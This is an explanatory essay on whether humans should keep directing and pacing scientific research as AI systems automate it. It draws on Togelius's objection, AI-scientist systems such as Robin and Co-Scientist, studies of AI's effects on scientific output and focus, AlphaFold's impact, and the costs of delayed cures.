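# Should humans stay in charge of scientific progress? What a human-set pace preserves and what it costs

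## What it would mean for humans to stay in charge of science

AI systems now do parts of scientific research that only people used to do, such as proposing hypotheses, analysing data and writing up results, and some of their builders want to automate the rest. Some scientists oppose full automation. They think people should keep directing research and setting its pace, even if that delays discoveries.

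Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who works on AI, put that view to its opponents in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. He listened to panelists describe how they planned to replace people at every level of the scientific process, then stood up and called what they were doing evil. He told them that the room was full of researchers, most of them young, who had come because they love research, and that automating all of it would take away a key source of meaning in their lives. One panelist asked whether he would really put the joy of doing science before a cure for cancer.

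In *Please, don't automate science!*, an essay he posted the next day, Togelius (2025) argued that science is already making great progress with people in charge, so we will eventually cure cancer and achieve fusion power and space travel. He granted that cutting people out might bring all this sooner, but he did not think the speed justified it. He considered it crucial that "we humans are in charge of our own progress", and thought a world in which people could no longer contribute usefully to science would be a disaster.

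Several of the people who came up to Togelius afterwards thought there was nothing to worry about, because some tasks in science would always need humans. He hoped they were right, but he wants his objection to hold even if they are wrong. He therefore distinguished *weak science automation*, in which AI does parts of the research while people keep roles that the work depends on, from *strong science automation*, in which AI does research so fully that human scientists are redundant. He objects only to the strong kind, and he thinks tools that make researchers more productive are great. He dismissed a panelist's suggestion that people could carry on with science as a hobby, the way they still play chess, and the reply that automation is coming whatever anyone wants. He also admitted that he does not know exactly how to steer towards tools and away from replacements.

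People who build AI scientists give different answers about whether they intend strong automation, and sometimes the answer changes with the occasion. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the mission of FutureHouse, their non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, is to automate scientific discovery. A year later, the press release for their paper in *Nature*, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), described Robin as an assistant to researchers and not a replacement. Sakana AI, a Japanese company with a system that writes whole research papers, expects human scientists to "move up the food chain", as Undark reported in *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Ross King, who built one of the first robots to do experimental biology on its own, is more open about aiming for strong automation.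 In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he restated the goal of AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and the top level of his scale of autonomy has no human intervention in discovery.

### Four things "in charge" can mean

A research project starts when somebody picks a question. Then come a hypothesis, a design for testing it, the execution of that design, the analysis of what came out, the checking of the work by the same people or by others, and finally acceptance, when a field builds on the result or a doctor or engineer acts on it. Real projects go back and forth between these stages. An *AI scientist*, as most people now use the phrase, is a system, usually several language-model agents working together, that carries out several of the stages with limited human input. (King is stricter and would keep the name for systems that integrate most of the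 loop, experiments included.)

People can be in charge of such a project in at least four ways:

- *Direction* is the choice of which questions get studied and to what end.
- *Participation* is doing research work on which the result depends.
- *Comprehension* is understanding a result well enough to explain it, check it and use it.
- Pace is the speed at which all this happens. Under a *human-set pace*, research moves no faster than people can direct and comprehend it.

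People often direct research that they neither do nor understand, and they did so long before AI. For example, a charity that pays for work on childhood leukaemia decides what a laboratory studies, but its trustees do none of the experiments and probably could not follow the methods section of the resulting paper.

AI widens the gap between directing research and understanding it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 at the AI company Anthropic. A staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and left every mathematical choice to the model. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie on the line, where the best earlier result was about 42%. Mathematicians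 then read and condensed the argument, and a proof-checking program verified each step. The person who chose the problem could not follow the proof, and the mathematicians understood it only after the model had found it.

A promise to keep "humans in the loop" therefore settles little, since a scientist who only types in a goal and reads the proposal at the end is in the loop. Togelius's phrase "in charge of our own progress" is similarly loose. It sounds like a demand that humans direct science, but most of his essay is about humans taking part in it. If a parliament voted on research goals every year and machines did everything else, people would direct science, but the result would still be the disaster he describes.

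### The argument in premises

Togelius wrote almost nothing about skill. That half of the case comes from others, among them Shah (2026), in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*. Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, has no quarrel with AI as an instrument. He fears a generation of researchers who never did the tedious reading, never had an experiment fail on them, and so never developed the judgment to tell what a paper means or whether a line of work should go on. Put the two halves together and the argument runs roughly like this:

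1. Using AI for research erodes people's expertise, or stops them from gaining it.
2. People need that expertise to judge and use results, including results that machines produce.
3. Doing and understanding science has value of its own, apart from what the results are good for.
4. People should govern their own progress.
5. These goods outweigh the cost of getting discoveries later.

If all five hold, people should direct research and set its pace, even at some cost in speed.

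The claims about expertise are factual. Researchers can measure whether skill declines and test whether people without it miss errors that others catch. The answers may change with the technology. If machines could reliably check other machines' work, people would need less expertise for that purpose than they do today. No experiment will settle whether science has value of its own or whether people should govern their own progress, because these are questions about value. The claim that the goods outweigh the delay involves both facts and values. It depends on how much later a cure would arrive and how many people would suffer in the meantime, which are hard factual questions. It also depends on how to weigh that suffering against the loss of a meaningful activity, which is a question about value.

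Three terms belong to the factual half. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice and never fully write down. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) illustrates all three with an example from the automated laboratory. An experienced chemist notices from how a pipette "feels" that something is wrong. She may lose that sense once robots do the pipetting, and a student who trains among robots may never gain it. The risk of never-skilling depends partly on whether anyone still gives beginners the work. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that for most tasks he would choose the company's latest model over a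 human research intern, and The Information expected human internships at OpenAI to be scarce.

The case for keeping humans in charge does not need every premise to be true. If the factual premises are true, even someone who cares only about cures has a reason to protect human skill, because scientists who cannot tell good results from bad will waste time and eventually hurt patients. There would then be less of a trade-off than the cancer question implies. If the factual premises are false, and machines can find and check results without skilled people, the case rests on values alone, and weighing the joy and dignity of research against earlier treatments becomes as uncomfortable as the panelist meant it to be.

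Each premise also supports a different kind of control. The need for expertise supports comprehension, and enough participation to keep people trained. The value of doing science supports participation. Self-government supports direction, but it supports slowness less than it may seem to. In *Making AI Political*, posted three weeks after the NeurIPS essay, Togelius argued that democratic politics should decide what society does with AI, and suggested mandating human decision-making in some roles. But an electorate could also govern its own progress, at least once, by listening to the whole debate and voting for the fastest automation available.

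The two halves are also in tension. Togelius welcomes weak automation and draws the line at human redundancy. But any erosion of skill would start well before that, under weak automation, while people are still involved and relying on their tools. Anyone who takes Shah's worry seriously therefore has to draw the line earlier.

People who want faster automation mostly dispute how its costs and benefits are weighed. King argues that climate change, antimicrobial resistance, cancer and future pandemics call for much more productive science, and he sees AI as the only feasible way to get it. One commenter on *In defence of the human agency*, a December 2025 forum post about the exchange, thought it obvious that scientists losing the privilege of doing research matters little compared with the progress at stake, and that Togelius was wrong to defend his position even more strongly. But the commenter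 added that scientists are relatively privileged and few, and that such systems will also affect other people, so scientists' loss is a poor guide to everyone else's.

### What AI did, and what people did, by late 2026

Two systems described in *Nature* on the same day in May 2026 show the division of labour in laboratory science. Robin, from FutureHouse, has the better-documented workflow, which is set out in the preprint *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Its literature-search agents went through 151 papers, and the system listed ten possible disease mechanisms. A language model compared the mechanisms in pairs and ranked them, putting first the idea of helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye engulf waste. A second search, of about 400 papers, produced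 a ranked list of 30 existing drugs that might do this.

The researchers tested the top five candidates in the lab. Robin's plan was to use fluorescently labelled fragments of light-sensing cells as the waste, but the team used beads because those were available. Another agent, Finch, analysed the measurements, and Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity. A second round of ten drugs produced the best candidate, ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. According to Nature Asia, the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

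Rodriques and colleagues called the intellectual framework of this work "entirely AI-driven", with people carrying out the physical experiments. This somewhat understates what people did. They picked the disease, changed the assay, and turned Robin's outlines into protocols that a person could follow at the bench. They also wrote the prompts for the data analysis, on which Finch relied heavily according to the preprint, and redid the analyses. The trade publication Clinical Laboratory International reported that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions from the same raw data. The analyses agreed on the direction of the effect but not its size. Finch found that ripasudil increased the engulfing of beads 7.5-fold, while the human analysis in the preprint found 1.75-fold. The published claims were also slightly more modest. According to the preprint's abstract, Robin automates the key intellectual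 steps of science. According to the *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reprinted, it automates hypothesis generation and data analysis, and the approach is "semi-autonomous".

Google's Co-Scientist concentrates on the early stages of research. A scientist gives it a goal. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), some agents then generate hypotheses from the literature, others criticise them, and a ranking agent runs a tournament of simulated debates between the hypotheses. Further agents combine and refine the winners and write a proposal for the scientist to review. In its best-known test, the system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. According to Google Cloud's slides, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), expert oncologists reviewed the proposals and chose which to test. The selected drugs showed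 promise in cell lines, but that is still far from a treatment.

King's scale of autonomy helps to classify these systems by how much people intervene. It doesn't measure how good or important the science is.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
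| 2 | Several linked tasks, possibly including hypotheses | Select, approve and pass information along repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments within a fixed question | Set the objective and the allowed actions |
| 4 | Runs a research programme within a broad field | Set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems and pursues them | Nothing that the discovery depends on |

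Robin and Co-Scientist fit level 2. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built for yeast genetics in the 2000s, had reached a higher level years earlier, though in a much narrower field. It formed hypotheses and physically ran its own experiments. Togelius's distinction becomes awkward at level 4, where people still set the goals and so have direction, but the scientists who used to do the work could all be redundant.

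AI research has moved further than the biology laboratories, partly because the experiments run on computers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's staff still decide what to work on, which ideas and findings deserve more effort, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary, and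 no one outside the company has repeated them.

Its competitor Anthropic reports a similar shift. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules when the company published its figures. He based his case on the dangers of fast AI progress, so it is independent of Togelius's argument.

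In newer experiments, AI also chooses the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person talks only to a management agent. After the initial instructions, the research agent gets fixed messages telling it to resume, plus criticism and a review from other agents.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, went further with ordinary commercial coding agents. They gave the agents a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, along with papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth. For theory, that comes close to level 4. The researchers had previously spent months building tools that kept them closely involved, because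 they assumed the work needed them. They concluded that their involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait.

*Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a paper on an autonomous system for plasma physics, argues by contrast that such systems should be designed with human steering as an integral part, that scientists should be able to understand a system's decisions, and that human researchers should re-examine its reports to resolve disputed results. Gusev and Bernal Neira can reply that their own supervision never produced in months what the unsupervised agents produced in a day. They found no major scientific error in the part of that output they had checked, but they cannot yet vouch for all of it, and they estimate that a full review would take them months.

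## What AI has changed in the output and direction of research

AI clearly makes some research output easier to produce, but more output doesn't always mean more discovery. Nobody knows yet, for example, how much of what Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents wrote is discovery. The panelist who asked whether the joy of science should come before a cure for cancer assumed that taking people out of research would bring the cure sooner. If AI mostly speeds up the production of papers, keeping people in charge delays discovery less than its critics think.

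### Scientists who use AI publish more, on narrower topics

The largest study of AI in science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to study scientists who use AI rather than the people who develop it.

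To find the papers that used AI, the team trained a language model called BERT to recognise them from their titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled a sample by hand. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, and the model had an F1-score of 0.875 against their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the decades in the data came before language models, and the most common methods include support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into categories. "AI" here usually means a pattern-finding tool used by a scientist who does everything else, so the results are weak evidence about systems like Robin.

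Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. (*New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, a University of Chicago release, gives this as 3.02 times *as many* papers, which is the safer reading.) Junior scientists, defined as those who had not yet led a project, became project leaders after 7.33 years if they used AI and after 8.70 years if they did not. But teams that used AI had fewer junior members, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other teams. The number of senior members fell much less.

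The picture for science as a whole was less cheerful. To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, found the average position *c* of each batch, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

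knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖, where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. The best explanation the team found was that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding had almost nothing to do with the difference.

They also found that papers citing the same earlier paper cited one another 22% less often when the earlier paper had used AI. In a young, active field, people who build on the same result usually also build on each other's work. Some of the researchers who built on AI papers seem to have done nearly the same work as one another without knowing it.

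The abstract of the *Nature* paper overstates the narrowing when it describes a shrinking of the "collective volume of scientific topics studied". The team compared AI papers, which are under 1% of the total, with other papers. Papers that share a method probably share some topics too, so one would expect a batch of AI papers to be narrower than a batch of papers that use any method. The comparison cannot show whether science would have covered more topics without AI.

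It is just as hard to establish what causes the individual gains, because scientists choose whether to use AI. Those who do may have more money, more ambition or better-connected supervisors, and might have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI. This comparison reduces the problem, but two scientists with the same early record can still differ in many ways that affect what they publish later. Hao and colleagues concede that they cannot fully identify the causal link. To do so, they would need an event that gave AI to one group of scientists and not to another, for reasons unrelated to how good they were.

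### Language models and the end of good prose as a signal

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied large language models, the tools that most scientists now think of as AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers shared online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing and neighbouring fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The researchers excluded papers in core AI fields from their analysis of output so that the boom in AI research would not distort the results.

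To detect the use of language models, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and identified the words it favoured. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that showed this pattern. Relative to similar authors who had not adopted, adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

The gains differed widely between groups, which the team identified roughly from names and institutions. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two archives. Scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% on arXiv and 46% on SSRN. One would expect this difference if the models mainly made it easier to write in a second language. That benefit is real and fair, but it means scientists write up research faster, not necessarily that they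 do research faster.

The language models that speed up writing also make it harder to judge a paper by its prose. Among manuscripts that people wrote unaided, those with more complex prose (longer sentences and words) were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Complex prose was never a good measure of quality, but it took effort and some command of the subject. Among manuscripts written with a language model, those with more complex prose were *less* likely to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They worry that editors who can no longer use the writing as a shortcut will rely on the author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt many of the people whom the models had helped.

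One of their findings seems to contradict the narrowing that Hao and colleagues reported. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than visitors from Google, and also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models changed their citations in the same direction. Both results can be true, because a scientist can read more widely and still choose a question with plenty of data. The two teams also studied mostly different technologies.

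Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause either. Their method can only detect that an author has adopted a language model when that author posts a paper, so the start of a busy period can look like an effect of adoption. It also misses people who edit the model's text heavily. The data stop in mid-2024, before research agents, and the researchers expected later systems to have much larger effects.

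### More papers for the same reviewers

Peer review was already overloaded before language models added more submissions. According to Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR grew 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024, and the number of reviewers did not keep up. ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so for most of that decade the growth had other causes, chiefly the popularity of AI as a subject.

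They also brought a new kind of error. After NeurIPS 2025, the conference where Togelius made his objection, a check of accepted papers found 100 references to work that does not exist, spread over 51 papers. Emami and colleagues report that ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers for the same fault. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, so this is a small share, and an invented reference does not make a paper's main result wrong. But neither the authors nor the reviewers caught these references, even though researchers in this field know the most about how language models make things up. Checking an experiment takes far longer than the minute needed to look up a reference, so it seems unlikely that reviewers who didn't check the references checked the experiments.

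### Can production rise while progress stalls?

In *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think scientific production has been outpacing progress for decades. Production means papers, which anyone can count, and progress means better understanding, which nobody can count directly. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures, progress stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox, and compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

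The bottleneck in research is mostly human attention, because a scientist can read only so many papers a year. A strange new idea has some chance of being read in a small field, but in a field with tens of thousands of papers a year, readers stick to work that is already famous, and authors who want readers stay close to it. Universities make this worse by hiring and promoting people for the number of papers they publish, since nobody can tell in time for a tenure decision which papers will matter. This makes a risky project that might yield one paper in five years a bad career move. If AI makes papers easier to write and nothing else changes, there will be more papers and even less attention for each.

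Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI could slow science even if overproduction is not the cause. Scientists who use AI tools without understanding them make mistakes that can take years to surface. Conventional machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none produced a clinically useful tool. Peer reviewers do not normally examine the code where such mistakes occur.

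A second danger is that good predictions can keep scientists from abandoning a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, by adding small circles to the orbits whenever observations disagreed. Improving their predictions would not have revealed that they had the wrong centre. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives radio as another example. The equations of electromagnetism implied waves that no one had yet detected, but a system trained only on the existing measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly and never found radio.

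Finally, scientists usually come to understand a problem by solving it. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) that graduate students left the subject, although plenty of good questions remained. He had already proved the results that would have earned others credit, and his papers were hard to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could have the same effect on whole fields, and could leave people with only an illusion of understanding.

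### Had human-led science already slowed?

The paradox depends on evidence that progress slowed while people did all the work. Narayanan and Kapoor offer five kinds and admit that each has flaws.

- Park and colleagues call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Such papers make up a falling share of the total. But citation habits have changed over the same period, and AlphaFold, which won a Nobel Prize, does not count as disruptive on this measure. Critics have also blamed an error in how Park's team plotted the data, which the team disputes.
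- Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles. The count grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated. New ideas often bring new words, though they don't have to.
- Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. They rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had grown enormously. The comparison leaves out everything since the 1980s.
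- Clancy looked at how old prize-winning work was. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had come out in the preceding 20 years, and by 2015 only 50% had. Perhaps great discoveries have become rarer, or perhaps committees take longer to recognise them.
- Bloom and colleagues found that steady improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy has required more and more researchers.

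The most serious objection is that most of this evidence concerns progress *per researcher* or per dollar. Chips, for example, kept improving at a steady rate, but it took far more people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. They consider the decline relative to inputs very clear, but are much less sure what has happened to total progress.

The cause is also disputed, and whether AI would help depends on it. If earlier scientists took the easy discoveries, each new one needs more work, and cheap machine labour is what science lacks. This is essentially King's case for automation. If scientists instead have more papers than they can absorb, cheap machine labour will make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the first explanation little weight, because better tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own. But Bloom's findings fit that explanation at least as well as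 they fit overproduction, and none of the other four measures rules it out.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had reposted the essay, raised a different objection, that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while the heads of AI companies who promise a century of progress in a decade have very different future systems in mind. This objection has since become stronger, because later systems have proved new theorems, and the argument about sloppy tool use does not obviously apply to a proof that a computer has verified. The argument about attention holds up better, because people cannot read too many papers even if the papers are all correct. It would fail only if machines did the reading as well, and people were content to let them.

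The slowdown is also awkward for Togelius, who counts on human-led science to find the cures eventually. If every step takes more scientists than the last, the cures could take a long time.

### A study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for a few months seemed to have measured discovery directly. The paper described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order, which would have removed the bias that arises when scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI. It counted new materials, patents and product prototypes, whereas other studies count papers. It reported large gains, and prominent economists praised it.

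In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It cited student privacy and did not say publicly what it had found. The paper's figures are unusable, even as a rough guide or an upper limit, because without trustworthy data there is no reason to think they are near the truth. The same applies when articles or reports from before May 2025 repeat them.

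### What happened after AlphaFold

AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, is the best-documented case of AI speeding up a step in science. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had worked out about 130,000 shapes in about fifty years. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the chain, often almost as accurately as an experiment. Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions in July 2021 and had over 200 million in a free database by 2022.

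Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, has described this as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Blekhman quotes the line with some scepticism in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. The comparison holds only if someone would otherwise have determined all those structures by hand, and no one would have. A better test is what scientists did once they had the predictions. The release is also close to the event that Hao and colleagues lacked, because it was a surprise and gave much more new information about some proteins than about others.

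Several years after AI predictions of protein structures became available, scientists were still determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before and publishing them in top journals, Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Hill and Stein had expected that the predictions might put experimenters out of work. Instead, experimenters had started using them as a first draft of a protein's shape, which they then fitted to their measurements. Such drafts used to be available only for proteins that resembled one already solved, and the use of predictions spread fastest for proteins that didn't. Hill and Stein suggest that the steady rate may mean experiments are still necessary, or that tenured specialists would simply rather keep doing what they are good at.

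Evidence on research beyond structural biology comes from comparing two groups of proteins. AlphaFold added little for proteins that had an experimental structure before 2021, but a great deal for those that didn't. After its release, basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the first. New papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it more plausible that its predictions caused the rise. This is good evidence that AI shifted research towards neglected proteins, but weaker evidence that it increased the total amount of research, because some scientists may just have switched from one group to the other.

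Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards the newly predicted proteins over three years. They counted published experiments that test whether a molecule binds to a protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work private.

Other economists find a different change in direction. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used the fact that AlphaFold2 predicts some proteins more confidently than others. After its release, experimenters deposited 41% more structures of a protein in the public archive if AlphaFold2 could predict all of it confidently. The increase came from follow-up work on proteins already in the archive, which rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that appeared tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. Scientists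 learned more about how known proteins move and what they bind to, but deposited fewer structures with really new shapes. Mohnen and Gans point out that today's experiments are the training data for the next system. A laboratory that works on a protein unlike the known ones improves that system a great deal but gets little of the benefit, so too few laboratories will do this work.

A 41% rise can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total because Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other. If experimenters moved their effort from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly to ones that it predicts well, the second group would rise relative to the first, and the total could stay the same.

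It is not yet clear whether AlphaFold widened or narrowed experimental work. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) followed 245,396 experimental structures over time and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2. Qian, whose 2026 study Hill and Stein summarise, found that experimenters moved away from well-predicted proteins, which is close to the opposite of what Mohnen and Gans found. The teams define novelty differently and compare different things, and these are recent working papers.

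The most favourable figures come from AlphaFold2's developer, Google DeepMind (2025), which reported that researchers who use it submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that work linked to it is twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article as typical work in structural biology. The analysis is by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, which examined 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and structures. The group's own account, *AI and science are colliding*, also reports more exploration but calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". Comparing users with other researchers is again complicated by who chooses to use AI. Another study that Hill and Stein summarise found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold.

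AlphaFold is weak automation in Togelius's sense because it does one well-defined task, and people choose the protein, run the experiments and interpret the result. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) concludes that AlphaFold has not completely replaced structural biologists' expertise. The best evidence that AI speeds up science therefore comes from a tool that Togelius would welcome, and it doesn't show how much faster science would go without human scientists.

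### Speed in different fields

When AI speeds up one step of a research project, the overall gain depends on how long the other steps take. If AI instantly does a step that used to take a share *s* of the project's time, the whole project runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Removing a tenth of the time makes the project 11% faster, removing half makes it twice as fast, and removing nine-tenths makes it ten times as fast.

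AI might speed up learning across a whole field in theory and computing, where proofs and simulations need no laboratory and agents can go from question to draft without waiting. The slowest step is then people reading the results, so a rule that research must wait for human comprehension would slow these fields most. But the evidence is individual cases, such as the Anthropic model's result on the Riemann hypothesis and Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents. Nobody has measured whether learning has sped up across a whole theoretical field, and Hao and colleagues left mathematics and computer science out of their study.

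In the social sciences, law and the humanities, the measured change is in how much scholars write. SSRN had the largest rise in output of the three archives, but there is no comparable evidence that scholars in those fields are finding things out faster.

Protein research had a sharply defined problem and fifty years of experimental results in a public archive, advantages that few other laboratory sciences share. When a field has both, AI can complete a slow step with very little time and effort, and scientists turn to questions they had neglected. Hao and colleagues fear that researchers will leave subjects where data are scarce, such as the origins of many natural phenomena, for easier ones.

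The panelist's challenge is strongest in medicine. Basic research on newly predicted proteins increased, but three years later early drug research on them had not visibly increased. Growing cells and following patients in trials still take time. Replacing scientists with machines would not shorten those steps unless the machines also needed fewer or shorter experiments, or chose drugs that failed less often.

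## What a human-set pace costs in delayed discoveries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that around 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. When a cure arrives two years late, everyone it would have saved in those two years is already dead. Togelius says human-led science will eventually cure cancer, but that cure may come too late for people who have cancer now.

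A slower pace also benefits one group at another's expense. Scientists, who are mostly healthy and comfortable, would keep work they love, while some patients would die because treatments came later. Few people would accept the same trade from a hospital that kept using a deadlier operation because its surgeons found it more satisfying. Bostrom makes a related point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the most to gain from its early arrival, so he thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should generally move faster than one that weights everyone equally.

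But 170,000 is the number of deaths from all causes. The harm from a particular delay depends on how many of those deaths the research would have prevented and how much longer the research actually takes because humans set its pace.

### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. According to Niko McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the results Amodei imagined include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. The 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He admits that all of this is guesswork.

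Amodei starts from the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. A small number of people make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

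He estimates a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because experiments take time and rarely work the first time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Running more projects in parallel produces more discoveries but doesn't speed up any single project.

The evidence for a factor of ten is thin. Some people may make repeated discoveries because an early success brought them money and the best students. The use of CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, but a researcher in 1990 would have had to pick it out from many other bacterial curiosities that led nowhere. Amodei also notes that promising ideas, such as the work behind mRNA vaccines, often waited years because other scientists did not support them. Better funding decisions could reduce some of these delays without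 AI.

Amodei describes something close to strong automation. He means a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, not just a tool for analysing data. It would either control lab robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor would tell graduate students. If he is right about the gain, and tools in human hands would not deliver most of it, then Togelius is asking patients to give up decades of medical progress.

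Nobody can check the forecast yet, because its timeline starts when powerful AI arrives. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further off.

### How slow steps limit the gain

Suppose that AI makes a share *p* of a project *s* times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*:

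overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

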